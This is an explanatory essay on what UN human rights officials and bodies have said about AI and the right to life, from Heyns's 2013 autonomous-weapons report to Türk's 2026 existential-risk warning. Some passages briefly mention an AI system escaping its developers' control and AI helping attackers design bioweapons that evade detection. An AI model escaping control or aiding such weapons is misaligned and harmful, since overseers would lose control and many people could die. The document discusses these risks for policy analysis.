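# What UN human rights officials have said about advanced AI and threats to life

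## Who speaks for human rights at the UN, and what the right to life requires

Human rights officials and expert bodies of the United Nations (UN) have been writing about artificial intelligence (AI) and threats to life since 2013. For about a decade, they hardly addressed the possibility that AI could kill people on a very large scale or end humanity. They wrote about harm to the rights of particular people and groups, such as those who might be killed by an autonomous weapon (a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention). Then, on 7 September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council in his opening statement, *HRC63* (2026), that advanced AI "could pose an existential risk to humanity". Researchers use "existential risk" to mean a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's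 future, but officials often use the phrase more loosely.

The legal weight of such a sentence depends on which part of the UN it comes from. At least four parts make statements on human rights, and people outside the system often treat them as one. None of the four can force a state or a company to act.

### The four kinds of speaker

The High Commissioner is the UN's chief human rights official. The General Assembly, in which every member state has a vote, created the post in December 1993 with the resolution *High Commissioner for the promotion and protection of all human rights* (1994). The Secretary-General appoints the High Commissioner, with the Assembly's approval, for a four-year term that can be renewed once. The tasks include advising governments on request, maintaining a dialogue with all governments, making recommendations to other UN bodies and working to prevent violations.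 The High Commissioner has no power to bind states and must respect their sovereignty and domestic jurisdiction, but has a public platform and a staff, the Office of the High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR) in Geneva, which investigates and writes reports. In the September speech, for instance, Türk mentioned an OHCHR team that was investigating violations by Israel and Hezbollah.

Türk, an Austrian jurist, took office in October 2022. In July 2026 the General Assembly extended his term until October 2030, by 144 votes to 10 with 13 abstentions, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly approves reappointment of Volker Türk* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the renewal, and the US representative warned that Washington would reassess its participation and funding, according to Hürriyet Daily News's *Türk's term as UN human rights chief extended despite US warnings*.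 The American position matters particularly for AI because several of the leading AI companies are American and the High Commissioner, who has no binding powers, depends on governments' willingness to listen.

The Human Rights Council is made up of 47 governments, which the General Assembly elects by secret ballot for three-year terms. The Assembly created the Council in 2006 with the resolution *Human Rights Council*. The Council reviews every UN member's human rights record, addresses violations, and can recommend to the Assembly how international human rights law should develop. Its resolutions are also non-binding recommendations, but they show what a group of governments was willing to support, which an expert's report cannot.

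Special Rapporteurs are unpaid independent experts whom the Council appoints to report on one subject or one country. The Council inherited this system in 2006 from its predecessor, the Commission on Human Rights. It renews each mandate and asks for reports. For example, it extended the mandate on Afghanistan by a year and scheduled the resulting report for 8 September 2026, according to the UN Human Rights Council's schedule (2026). At its autumn 2025 session, the Council held 21 dialogues with Special Rapporteurs and holders of similar mandates, 14 on themes and 7 on countries, by the count in the Universal Rights Group's *Report on the 60th session of the Human Rights Council*.

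A Rapporteur's report does not commit the UN or any government, but Rapporteurs can make stronger statements than an official who has to keep talking to every government. In an example unrelated to AI, several UN experts and Rapporteurs have used the word "genocide" about Gaza, and critics have faulted Türk for not doing so, according to Hürriyet Daily News.

The Human Rights Committee is a different body from the Council, despite the similar name. Its 18 members monitor one treaty, the *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966). The states that have joined the Covenant nominate and elect the members, who serve in a personal capacity and do not represent their governments. The Committee comments on the record of individual states and decides complaints from individuals. It also writes "general comments", which explain to all the parties what an article of the treaty requires.

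The Committee's words carry the most legal weight of the four, because it is interpreting a treaty that binds its parties, though there is some dispute about how much weight. The UN Human Rights Committee (2009) acknowledged that it is not a court, but said its decisions on complaints have some of the main characteristics of a judicial decision. The International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, held in *Case Concerning Ahmadou Sadio Diallo* (2010) that it had no obligation to follow the Committee's reading of the Covenant but should give that reading "great weight". Machiko Kanetake, a scholar of international law at Utrecht University, found that national judges are highly selective in how they respond to bodies of this kind, and that some avoid, discount or openly contest the bodies' interpretations. A general comment is therefore strong evidence of what the Covenant requires,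 but a government can still dispute it.

### Article 6 and General Comment 36

Under article 6 of the Covenant, every human being has an "inherent right to life", the law must protect that right, and nobody may be "arbitrarily deprived" of life. The rest of the article is mostly about the death penalty. Under article 2, each state undertakes to "respect" the rights in the Covenant, which means not violating them itself, and to "ensure" them, which includes protecting people from violations by others. Under article 4, a state may suspend some rights in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but never the right to life. The Covenant has been in force since 1976 and, according to Wikipedia, has 175 states as parties.

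In autumn 2018 the Committee adopted *General comment No. 36*, a long interpretation of article 6. Yuval Shany, then the Committee's chair, called it an "authoritative statement" of the obligations that follow from the right to life, in a press release that IDPC reposted as *UN Human Rights Committee publishes new general comment* (2018). The comment does not contain the phrase "artificial intelligence", but it matters for AI because it describes the duty to protect life so broadly.

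According to paragraph 18, states must adopt any appropriate laws or other measures to protect life from "all reasonably foreseeable threats", including threats from private persons and companies. Paragraph 21 limits this to a duty of due diligence, which requires a state to take reasonable steps that do not impose disproportionate burdens on it. Under paragraph 7, a state can violate article 6 by failing to deal with a life-threatening situation even if no one is killed. Under paragraph 22, a state must also regulate activities on its territory, including those of companies, that have a "direct and reasonably foreseeable impact" on the lives of people abroad.

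These paragraphs set no upper limit on the number of deaths. If the duty covers a threat to one person, it also covers a reasonably foreseeable threat to a million people. This is an inference from the wording, which the Committee did not state explicitly for new technologies.

General Comment 36 does discuss very large numbers of deaths elsewhere, most clearly in paragraph 66, on nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, which can destroy human life "on a catastrophic scale". The Committee wrote that threatening to use or using such weapons is incompatible with respect for the right to life. States must stop them from spreading, keep them out of the hands of non-state groups, refrain from developing or using them, destroy existing stocks and guard against accidental use. They must do so "in accordance with their international obligations", which ties these duties to existing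 law and disarmament treaties. The Committee had already devoted a general comment to nuclear weapons in 1984, one of two that General Comment 36 replaced in 2018.

In paragraphs 69 and 70, the Committee wrote that war kills many thousands of people every year and that efforts to avert it are among the most important safeguards of the right to life. It also wrote that a state violates article 6 if its act of aggression causes deaths.

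In paragraph 62, the Committee counted environmental degradation, climate change and unsustainable development among the gravest dangers to the right to life of people alive now and of "future generations". It gave no death toll, but a threat to whole generations is a threat on a very large scale. It said states should preserve the environment, assess the impact of projects, consult other states and take into account the precautionary approach, the principle that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay action against serious harm.

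The part of General Comment 36 closest to AI is paragraph 65, on autonomous weapons, which concerns how a machine would come to kill someone rather than how many people would die. The Committee said that weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raise difficult questions about the right to life, including who is legally responsible when they kill. In its view, states should not develop and put such weapons into operation unless it has been established that their use conforms with article 6 and other international law.

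The text never mentions extinction, and comes closest when it refers to future generations. Article 6 gives a right to "every human being", so on a plain reading extinction would be the largest possible violation, because it would kill everyone who holds that right at once. But many researchers consider extinction worse than a catastrophe with survivors because it would prevent all future people from being born, and Article 6 does not obviously give those people any rights.

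### An easy case

Suppose a private company stores toxic gas in a tank next to a town, and government inspectors have reported in writing that the valves are corroding. The state itself has harmed nobody. What does article 6 require of the government?

The state's duty covers threats from companies, so it applies even though the tank is private property. The state also knew of the danger, because its own inspectors wrote the report. It must have a law that sets safety standards for such plants, and an authority that supervises them and can enforce the standards. Once the report arrives, that authority has to use its powers, for instance by ordering the company to replace the valves and empty the tank in the meantime. The state does not have to ban the chemical industry, which would be a disproportionate burden. According to paragraph 26, it should also have disaster plans where necessary,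 here presumably a warning system and a way to evacuate the town. If the gas could drift over a border, the duty also covers the people on the other side.

Suppose the government does nothing about the report. It may already be in violation, even though the tank hasn't leaked. If the tank then leaks and people die, paragraphs 27 and 28 also require the government to carry out a prompt and independent investigation, normally a criminal one, provide reparation if there was a violation, and take steps to prevent a repetition. Where the Committee mentioned industrial accidents, it cited a similar case, *Öneryıldız v. Turkey*, in which the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Turkey in 2004 over a fatal methane explosion at a rubbish tip. Experts had warned the authorities about the danger beforehand.

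The case is easy because nobody disputes the danger. It would be harder if the tank were of a new design, no tank like it had ever failed, and competent engineers disagreed about whether it could. It would then be unclear whether the threat was "reasonably foreseeable", because the Committee gave no probability above which a threat counts and no rule for what to do when experts disagree. The precautionary approach would help, but the Committee mentioned it only in connection with the environment. Applying article 6 to catastrophic risks from AI raises the same problem. Much of the rest of the plant case applies fairly well to AI, since the danger comes from a private company, a government has the power to regulate it, and the effects could cross borders.

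### How large a harm, and how strong a statement

Two questions help to place anything a UN human rights official or body has said about AI and life.

Speakers may have harms of different scales in mind. The smallest is the deaths of particular people, such as those whom a weapon misidentifies. A catastrophe means deaths or damage on a very large scale, but short of human extinction. The largest is extinction, in which all humans die.

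It also matters whether the speaker was warning that something could happen, recommending that somebody act, or stating that the law already requires it. The verb is a rough guide. In General Comment 36, the Committee generally used "must" to state a duty and "should" to ask for something less strict, though the distinction is not always clear.

| Paragraphs of General Comment 36 | Size of the harm | Strength of the statement |
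|---|---|---|
| 18 and 21: foreseeable threats, including from companies | Any size | Duty ("must") |
| 26: disaster plans | Large accidents and disasters, including "massive cyberattacks" | Recommendation ("should") |
| 62: environment and climate | Present and future generations | Mostly recommendation, resting on a general duty |
| 65: autonomous weapons | No size given | Duty to consider the effect on the right to life; recommendation not to deploy without proof of lawfulness |
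| 66: weapons of mass destruction | Catastrophe | Duty, within existing international obligations |

The speaker's position matters as well as the verb. Neither a Special Rapporteur nor the High Commissioner creates a duty by writing that states "must" do something. Either can point to a duty that already exists under the Covenant, and the argument then depends on whether they have read the Covenant correctly. A Rapporteur's recommendation can gain weight later if a body with more authority adopts it. Something similar happened with autonomous weapons when the Committee cited, in the footnote to paragraph 65, a report that Special Rapporteur Christof Heyns had written five years earlier.

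## 2013 to 2018: Christof Heyns's report on autonomous weapons and what came of it

Heyns was a law professor at the University of Pretoria in South Africa. In 2010 he became Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, reporting to the Council on unlawful killings. He also wrote about the death penalty and police use of force at demonstrations. According to the University of Pretoria's *Prof Christof Heyns placed the issue of autonomous weapon systems*, he said none of his earlier reports had drawn a response like that to the report on autonomous weapons, which "clearly hit a raw nerve".

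Heyns's predecessor, Philip Alston, had asked in 2010 for a group of experts to study robotic weapons. Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, went further and asked states to halt most work on autonomous weapons, which, as far as he knew, nobody had yet deployed. He called them "lethal autonomous robotics" and used a standard definition that both the US Department of Defense and campaigners for a ban had endorsed.

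A drone pilot who decides when to fire is "in the loop". With a fully autonomous weapon, people still set the goals and switch the machine on, but the machine picks the target. Between the two, a person "on the loop" watches the machine and can override it. Heyns suspected that the override could become a formality, because the machine may decide within nanoseconds and the supervisor may not be able to see the basis for the decision. He counted such weapons as autonomous too.

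### The moratorium proposal

Heyns recommended that the Council call on every state to declare its own moratorium until there was an international framework for these weapons. At a minimum, each state would stop making and testing them, buying or transferring them, and deploying or using them. The list does not include research. Heyns knew that arms treaties can restrict research, but he wrote that the importance of free scientific study was a powerful disincentive to regulating research and development.

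He also wanted the Council to invite the High Commissioner to convene a high-level panel, with experts in fields such as law, robotics, military operations and philosophy. The panel would have a year to report on the state of the technology, say whether existing law was adequate and propose a framework.

Heyns argued for acting early because, although little may be known about a technology's risks before it exists, vested interests may prevent any control once it does. Governments that could build the weapons said they did not envisage using them. Heyns was not reassured, because armies had first used aeroplanes and drones only for surveillance, then dropped that restraint when they saw an advantage in attacking with them. He therefore put the burden of proof on those who wanted to deploy the weapons, and said they would need "considerable proof".

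Heyns was asking for a pause, and he left open whether some uses might later prove acceptable. He praised a 2012 directive in which the US Department of Defense barred developing or fielding such weapons unless officials followed certain procedures.

The definition covered more weapons than Heyns seems to have intended. The US delegate told the Council that it already applied to some American missile defences, which had been in service for decades and could run autonomously under human supervision. A state that applied the moratorium literally might have had to switch off the systems protecting its ships.

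### The arguments and the replies to them

Some of Heyns's arguments concern the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law. Its rule of distinction forbids attacks on civilians. Its rule of proportionality requires an attacker to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the expected military advantage.

Heyns doubted that a machine could reliably recognise a soldier who was wounded or surrendering. Identifying fighters would be harder still in a counter-insurgency, where often only their behaviour distinguishes them from civilians. Proportionality depends more on judgement than on perception, because the value of a target changes during a battle and the usual legal tests rely on ideas such as good faith and what a "reasonable military commander" would do.

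Supporters of the weapons replied that robots should be compared with human soldiers, who often do badly. A frightened soldier unsure whether a stranger is armed may shoot at once, whereas a robot can move closer and fire only if someone fires at it. Robots would not act out of revenge, panic or fear, they do not rape, and they can record what they do. The roboticist Ronald Arkin had proposed building an "ethical governor" into military robots to keep them within the law. If such a governor worked better than human judgement, states might even have a duty to use robots.

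Heyns accepted much of this, but answered that robots also lack compassion and intuition and might not recognise an illegal order. He concluded that some autonomous weapons would comply with the law in some settings, such as a system that only returned fire on a traditional battlefield. Others would not, such as one that had to tell a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes. Where a weapon cannot reliably make that distinction, he wrote, using it is unlawful. He was stating existing law, which goes further than making a recommendation. But the argument supports limits on use better than a complete halt, and it gets weaker as the machines improve.

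A second set of problems follows an unlawful killing, because nobody can punish a robot. A commander is answerable for subordinates' crimes if the commander knew or should have known of them and did nothing, but a commander may not understand a robot's software well enough for that test to make sense. Programmers and manufacturers might also be held responsible, but many people build such a system and probably none of them understands all of it. Victims would have to sue in a foreign country, often without the money to do so. Heyns wrote that if the nature of a weapon makes it impossible to hold anyone responsible, its use should be considered unethical and unlawful.

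He also listed possible remedies. States could assign responsibility before deployment, divide it among several people, change the rules on commanders' responsibility, or require every lethal use to be recorded and reviewed. If any of these worked, accountability would become a condition for using the weapons rather than a reason to reject them.

Heyns also thought the weapons could make war easier to start. People don't want to be killed, lose relatives or kill others, and this restrains governments. If a state can send machines instead, its public may lose interest and let officials decide on war as a financial or diplomatic matter. Even if each war killed fewer people, there could be more wars and more deaths in total.

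The obvious objection is that the same reasoning would count against smart bombs and any other weapon that lowers casualties. Heyns answered that reducing the danger to one's own soldiers is fundamentally different from removing it, and that when one side risks only money, the result is closer to "one-sided killing" than to war. This distinction is not very convincing, since a drone pilot thousands of miles away is already out of danger, and Heyns described autonomous weapons as taking the problems of drones to their extreme. His point about total deaths is stronger, but it is a prediction for which he had little evidence.

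The last argument applies however well the machines perform. Heyns asked whether it would be "inherently wrong" to let them decide whom to kill, including enemy fighters, even if they obeyed the law and on average saved lives. He called this an overriding consideration. He reported the philosopher Peter Asaro's view that the law of armed conflict implicitly requires a human decision to use lethal force. If Asaro is right, any killing that a machine decides on is arbitrary, however accurate, and article 6 of the Covenant forbids arbitrary killing. Heyns also argued on moral grounds that a human being should deliberate over each death and bear the weight of it. He wrote that machines "lack morality and mortality" and so should not have power over life and death.

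This argument is the most durable of the four because it would still apply however much the technology improved. It is also the easiest to reject outright, since someone who cares mainly about how many people die will prefer the machine that kills fewer. Heyns acknowledged the view that rejecting the technology altogether could be a failure to protect life. Asaro's legal interpretation was new, and Heyns cited no court that had adopted it.

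### How large a harm Heyns had in mind

Most of the victims the report describes are individuals, such as a civilian whom a robot mistakes for a fighter or a suspect whom a state kills far from any battlefield. Heyns also feared that governments would use autonomous weapons at home to suppress demonstrations or terrorise the population.

Heyns wrote of malfunctions that "unlikely errors can still be catastrophic", but he described no such error and did not say how many people one could kill. He warned that criminals or other private groups could hack the weapons and turn them on a state or on civilians. He also expected the weapons to spread to armed groups and to states that might program them with less regard for the law. He noted that autonomous systems may behave unpredictably, especially when they meet other autonomous systems. It is easy to infer from this that two armies' machines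 could start a war nobody intended, but Heyns did not say so.

Heyns's largest fears were political: permanent, low-level armed conflict and damage to the "minimum world order" that international law preserves. He also repeated a comparison between the robotics revolution and the arrival of gunpowder and nuclear bombs, but the comparison was about how much robots would change warfare, not how many people they could kill at once.

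Heyns considered more powerful AI but set it aside. He wrote that autonomy in a weapon is nothing like free will, and that "sentient robots, or strong artificial intelligence are not currently in the picture". In a footnote, he also dismissed "the Singularity", which usually refers to a point at which machines improve themselves beyond human understanding or control. Setting these possibilities aside was reasonable in 2013, but as a result the report does not cover the kind of AI that Türk warned about in 2026. The report discusses harms well beyond battlefield deaths, but it does not describe a catastrophe in any detail or mention human extinction.

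### How states responded

Heyns presented the report to the Council on 30 May 2013, saying that "war without reflection is mechanical slaughter" and asking for a "collective pause worldwide" (UN News, *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*). About two dozen states replied, in the first debate on the subject in an international forum. Wareham (2013) published their statements in *Report on outreach on the UN report on ‘lethal autonomous robotics’* on behalf of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban on autonomous weapons.

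Cuba and Sierra Leone supported the moratorium. Pakistan found it too weak and asked states to consider a ban, citing the existing ban on laser weapons designed to blind people. The UN's disarmament office used the same example to argue that states can act before a weapon has fully emerged. Russia's delegate said autonomous weapons could significantly undermine the international legal system, and China's delegate said discussion was still at a very early stage.

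Britain was the most opposed. Its delegate said that existing law was sufficient and that Britain would not support a ban. According to *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*, by the British disarmament group Article 36, Britain was also the only state to reject the moratorium. Heyns agreed that existing law applied to these weapons but not that it was enough. If he was right about accountability, a violation could go unpunished even though the law was clear.

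The objection that the Council was the wrong forum had more effect. Britain, the United States and the European Union said the subject belonged with experts on arms control or the law of war. France proposed discussing it under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty under which states ban or restrict particular weapons. It also questioned why the Council should single out one means of killing when the principle was the same for all of them.

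In November 2013 the parties to the Convention put the subject on their agenda. Heyns welcomed this, but in 2014 he urged the Council to stay involved. He argued that the weapons also raised questions about life and dignity, and that a lasting solution was less likely if disarmament bodies or human rights bodies worked alone. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots reprinted the passage in *Report of the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2014). Brazil and Pakistan agreed that the Council should keep considering the subject. The United States, Britain and Australia still wanted disarmament bodies to handle it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Killer robots in the 26th Human Rights Council* (2014).

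The main negotiations have taken place under the Convention, largely as they wanted. In 2018, the Human Rights Committee took up Heyns's concerns in General Comment 36.

### Treaty talks and the drones of 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention since May 2014. They decide by consensus, so one government can block a treaty that most others want.

In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, asked states to agree on bans and restrictions on autonomous weapons by 2026. On 24 August 2026, with no treaty in place, they renewed the call "with even greater urgency", according to *World must rein in autonomous weapons* (Hürriyet Daily News). They said the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" (*UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*,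 The Irish Times, 2026).

Two weeks later, Türk told the Human Rights Council he was "horrified" by reports that fully autonomous Russian drones had killed three Ukrainians in August, and added that Ukraine had reportedly field-tested such weapons too. *AI could pose 'existential' risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* (2026) says that Reuters had not verified the reports and that Russia's diplomatic mission did not immediately respond to a request for comment. If the reports are accurate, the point by which Heyns wanted action has passed.

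Türk joined calls for an "urgent prohibition" of weapons that can take lives without human involvement. This went further than Heyns, who had asked only for a pause while states worked out their position, but it was still a recommendation. Türk made the call while discussing the war in Ukraine. He warned about existential risk later in the speech, in a separate passage on AI, and did not connect that warning to autonomous weapons.

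The Convention's parties met in Geneva from 16 November for a review conference. Halfway through, 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Russia had blocked the agenda on the first day, and at the end it refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to Løvold's (2026) *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it would contain or whether it would be binding. The moratoria Heyns proposed in 2013 were to last until there was an international framework, and there still isn't one.

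Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the Convention, as states did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Such a treaty would not bind Russia or any other state that did not join.

### How far the precedent reaches

Heyns's report is a clear example of a UN human rights expert asking states to halt a technology before they use it, on the ground that it threatens the right to life. He did not estimate how likely the harm was. He argued that some steps would be hard to reverse, and that anyone who wanted to take them should first show that the steps were safe. An official worried about advanced AI could make the same argument, which would help where experts disagree about whether a danger is foreseeable.

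However, Heyns was asking governments to give up fairly little. An army that does without a new weapon gives up a military advantage. A halt to general-purpose AI would also affect everyone who uses it for medicine, research or ordinary work, so governments could reasonably ask for stronger evidence before agreeing to one.

Weapons are also built to kill, so Heyns did not have to explain how they would cause deaths. Anyone who warns that general-purpose AI threatens life has to show how a system made for other purposes would kill people, through misuse, an accident or a loss of control. The law on general-purpose AI is also less developed. Heyns could cite a treaty rule that requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful before they adopt it, but that rule does not cover civilian software.

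Some of Heyns's arguments apply to general-purpose AI better than others. His argument about dignity depends on a machine selecting a person to kill, so it would hardly apply to a disaster in which no machine selected anyone. His argument about responsibility fits better, because many people build these systems and nobody fully understands them. Heyns also warned that robotic weapons were hard to regulate because civilian and military robots share so much technology, and he reported experts' advice to regulate the use of the technology rather than the technology itself. That advice helps less with general-purpose AI if the danger is that a system escapes its developers' control, because it could then do harm before anyone had put it to use.

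## 2019 to August 2026: Council resolutions and Türk on generative AI

Heyns wrote about machines built to kill. The Human Rights Council took up digital technology more broadly in July 2019, when its members adopted *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2019) without a vote. They asked the Council's Advisory Committee to report on how such technologies might affect human rights. The committee is a group of 18 independent experts who serve as the Council's "think tank", according to Raja (2025), in *HRC's "think tank" holds its 33rd session from 17 to 21 February*.

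The Council's 2019 resolution observed that technology might change "at an exponential pace" and that the effects on human rights were "not fully understood", but it did not mention AI or the right to life. The Council repeated the point in 2021 and 2023 but never described what might go wrong if people failed to keep up.

The 2021 resolution had the same title but went to a vote. Forty-four states supported it, including Britain, India and Russia, and none opposed it. China, Eritrea and Venezuela abstained. This time the Council listed rights that digital technologies might endanger, such as equality, free expression, peaceful assembly and privacy. The list was open-ended, but it did not include the right to life. The Council also stressed the importance of safeguards and human oversight, but it still did not name AI.

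It asked OHCHR to consult experts on how technology companies should apply the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Council had endorsed in 2011. Under the principles, companies should avoid harming people's rights and practise human rights due diligence, an ongoing process of finding, preventing and answering for harm their activities may cause. The principles are not a treaty, so a company does not break international law simply by ignoring them.

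The Council adopted its 2023 resolution in July, again without a vote, when ChatGPT had been publicly available for more than half a year. The resolution included several paragraphs on AI. It put the right to life first in its list of rights at risk from digital technologies in general, but its paragraph on the dangers of AI gave privacy, free expression, freedom of thought, equal protection and a fair hearing as examples. That paragraph's closest reference to loss of life was a warning that AI can intensify disinformation and hate speech, which may lead to violence. The Council added that some uses of AI present "an unacceptable risk to human rights", but did not identify them or ask states to ban them.

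Another paragraph of the 2023 resolution is more useful to anyone worried about larger dangers. It covers protecting individuals from harm that AI systems cause, and lists ensuring that the systems are safe, assessing their impact, exercising due diligence, and providing human oversight and legal responsibility. The paragraph does not limit the size of the harm, so a government could cite it in support of testing AI models for dangerous capabilities. But the Council only highlighted "the need to pay particular attention to" these measures, which is weaker than recommending a particular one and much weaker than stating a duty. The resolution does not mention catastrophe or people losing control of an AI system.

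The Council adopted a fourth resolution in the series, 59/11, on 7 July 2025, again without a vote. This means that no member objected strongly enough to request one, which has some significance because the members include rivals. Adopting resolutions this way also tends to limit the wording to what the most reluctant members will accept.

### The military resolution and the study it produced

An October 2022 resolution on military technology shows the effect of such bargaining. Austria and five Latin American states, none of them then a member of the Council, proposed it. Their draft of 30 September stressed "the importance of human decision-making over the use of force". The text the Council adopted a week later, *Human rights implications of new and emerging technologies in the military domain*, dropped those words and kept only "the imperative of a human remaining central in the use of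 force".

The change matters because a person can be central to an attack without deciding on it. Heyns's supervisor "on the loop", who can only override the machine's choices, arguably meets the adopted wording but not the draft. The Council also removed a reference to "certain forms of automated decision-making" as a possible cause of violations. The adopted text refers to machine learning but does not name AI or mention the right to life. The Council did acknowledge in the text that the technologies may "create unpredictability of outcomes".

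The resolution's main effect was to commission a study from the Advisory Committee, and the study went much further than the resolution. The UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee (2025) repeatedly named the right to life, cited Heyns's 2013 report, and treated how much real control humans have over military technology as one of the main concerns. It also discussed two ways AI could contribute to deaths on a catastrophic scale.

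One risk is biological weapons. The experts wrote that AI combined with synthetic biology, the redesign of organisms for particular purposes, could lead to entirely new organisms and unforeseen dangerous agents. AI could also give malicious people sensitive knowledge. An attacker might design a weapon to evade existing detection systems or resemble a natural outbreak, which would delay the response and make victims harder to treat. The experts recommended strengthening the treaty that bans biological weapons, investing in biosecurity and researching defences. They did not ask for a new prohibition because the treaty applies whatever technology is used to make the weapons.

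The other is through the systems that governments use to command nuclear weapons. AI's role there seems to be mostly in early warning, intelligence and support for human decisions, but the experts feared that states would adopt more of it too soon, for strategic advantage or for fear of falling behind. They said a system might mistake harmless activity for an attack. The officers on duty might trust it over their own judgement (automation bias), and its speed might leave them too little time to exercise effective control. An enemy could also break into the system or corrupt its training data.

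The experts did not estimate how many people might die in either case, and their framework sometimes fits the subject badly. After explaining that an enemy could corrupt the training data of an AI system in nuclear command, they described the resulting danger as a violation of the right to non-discrimination. Discrimination is a real concern with bad data in most settings, but it would not be the main one if the faulty decision were to launch a missile.

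According to the study, a state has a duty of due diligence if it has the means to prevent a violation and knew, or should have known, of the risk. The experts thought that deploying these technologies probably calls for a higher standard of care than usual. They also said states should regulate more strictly, or ban, high-risk technologies that pose serious threats to life, health or personal security. The Council was free to ignore this recommendation, which came from advisers. When the Committee presented the study in September 2025, India's delegate took note of it and recalled that India had raised concerns about the topic at earlier sessions, according to the Permanent Mission of India in Geneva's *Statement by India under Agenda Item 5* (2025).

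The study also warns that automation and AI may lead to a loss of meaningful human control, a phrase already in the February 2025 draft that Raja summarised. Here it means that soldiers and commanders no longer really decide what a weapon does, whereas researchers who worry about extinction usually use "loss of control" to mean that a very capable system pursues its own aims and people cannot stop it.

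### Present harms and extinction

Türk first spoke out strongly about AI on 18 February 2023, four months after taking office and in the week when more than 60 countries called for regulation of military AI. He said he was "deeply disturbed" by the potential for harm from recent advances. "Human agency, human dignity and all human rights are at serious risk," he said, according to Dawn (2023), and he asked governments and companies to put effective guardrails in place quickly. He did not describe a disaster or single out the right to life, though "all human rights" must include it.

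In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with many researchers, signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the statement. Critics, including AI ethics researchers, objected that talk of extinction drew attention away from the harm AI was already doing. People who took the risk seriously replied that there was no need to choose, because the same safeguards would address both problems.

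Türk made his fullest statement of 2023 on 12 July, two days before the Council adopted its third resolution. In the speech, *Artificial intelligence must be based on human rights* (2023), he said that AI could, for example, strengthen authoritarian governments, operate lethal autonomous weapons, and make surveillance and censorship more powerful. He said that regulation should start from the harm people were suffering and were likely to suffer. He did not mention the extinction statement or take a side on it. When he spoke of a threat to our existence, he meant the planet's environmental crisis.

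Türk's proposals were broader than his examples. He wanted developers to assess the risks of an AI system before, during and after its use, with independent oversight and remedies for people it harmed. He rejected the idea that the industry could regulate itself. He said governments should ban any AI technology that cannot operate in line with human rights law, or suspend it until adequate protections are in place. He also suggested an international advisory body for technologies that pose special risks. A system that seriously endangered millions of lives would presumably meet his test for a ban, although he did not apply the test to such a case.

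The claim that the same safeguards serve both purposes is partly right. An independent body with the power to examine AI models and block their release can check for racial bias and for help with biological weapons in the same review. Legal liability gives companies reason to be careful about both. But auditing the data behind a system that decides on loans does nothing to prevent a catastrophe, and protecting a powerful model from theft doesn't help someone whom a facial recognition system has misidentified. Regulators with small budgets have to decide which safeguards to put in place first.

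Remedies are a harder problem because, after a large catastrophe, a state might no longer be able to investigate or to compensate the victims, both of which human rights law requires. After extinction, nobody would be left to do either or to benefit. Someone who takes the largest risks seriously therefore has to rely almost entirely on prevention and act before there are any victims. Türk starts from the harm people are suffering or are likely to suffer, and that approach allows for such prevention only if the disaster counts as likely.

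There is little sign that talk of extinction drew the Council's attention away from other issues. Its 2023 resolution came about six weeks after the statement and was almost entirely about present harms. Legislators or journalists may still have been distracted, and the criticism would matter most in their case.

OHCHR's own work on generative AI also started from existing rights. Its B-Tech project, which advises technology companies on the Guiding Principles, listed risks from generative AI by the right at stake, including freedom from physical and psychological harm, privacy, and the rights of the child. This makes it easy to see whose rights an AI product might violate, but the list has no obvious place for a catastrophe that would violate most of those rights at once.

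Türk said at Stanford University on 14 February 2024 that vast numbers of people were "already" feeling the "unparalleled human rights impacts of advanced AI", according to Stanford HAI's *Where Generative AI Meets Human Rights* (2024). He called human rights law the one cross-cutting set of laws available for dealing with "these colossal challenges". Peggy Hicks, a senior OHCHR official, complained at the same event that people talked about AI as if it would either destroy the world or save it, and she wanted them to find a way to discuss the dangers and benefits together. She also said that the UN had called for a pause in the use of AI where violations were most likely, but that AI seemed to be advancing fastest in those areas and governments were writing exceptions for national security and the police.

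### From Frankenstein's monster to drug trials

In November 2025 Türk opened the UN's annual forum on business and human rights in Geneva. He said that when powerful technology companies introduce something like generative AI, "human rights can be the first casualty". He warned that people might exploit the technology for political or economic gain, and that it could then "manipulate, distort and distract", according to UN News' *UN rights chief*.

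Sharma (2026), in *UN rights chief*, interviewed Türk in New Delhi in February 2026, during an international summit on AI, and asked him for the biggest human rights risks from AI's rapid expansion. Türk named inequity, since the technology should be developed and used everywhere, and then bias and discrimination. The summary above the interview calls these the biggest risks. Türk named them in answer to a question about the biggest risks, but he did not use the word "biggest" himself or explicitly rank them above other dangers.

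Later in the interview he compared AI to Frankenstein's monster: "you develop something that you don't control anymore." He was talking about developers with a "very superficial knowledge" of fundamental principles, not about machines that escape human control. His example was Myanmar, where hate speech against the Rohingya minority spread on social media and the companies did not understand or manage their products' effects on society. He came closer to warning about machines escaping human control at the end of the interview, when he said that without a better vision the world could end up with "wars that are no longer controlled by humans".

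On 18 June 2026 OHCHR published a report on what human rights law requires of states at every stage of an AI system's life. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2026), the report's central concept is human rights due diligence. Covering every stage is important for large-scale risk. If a state's obligations begin while a company is still developing a model, they cover harm the model does before anyone deploys it.

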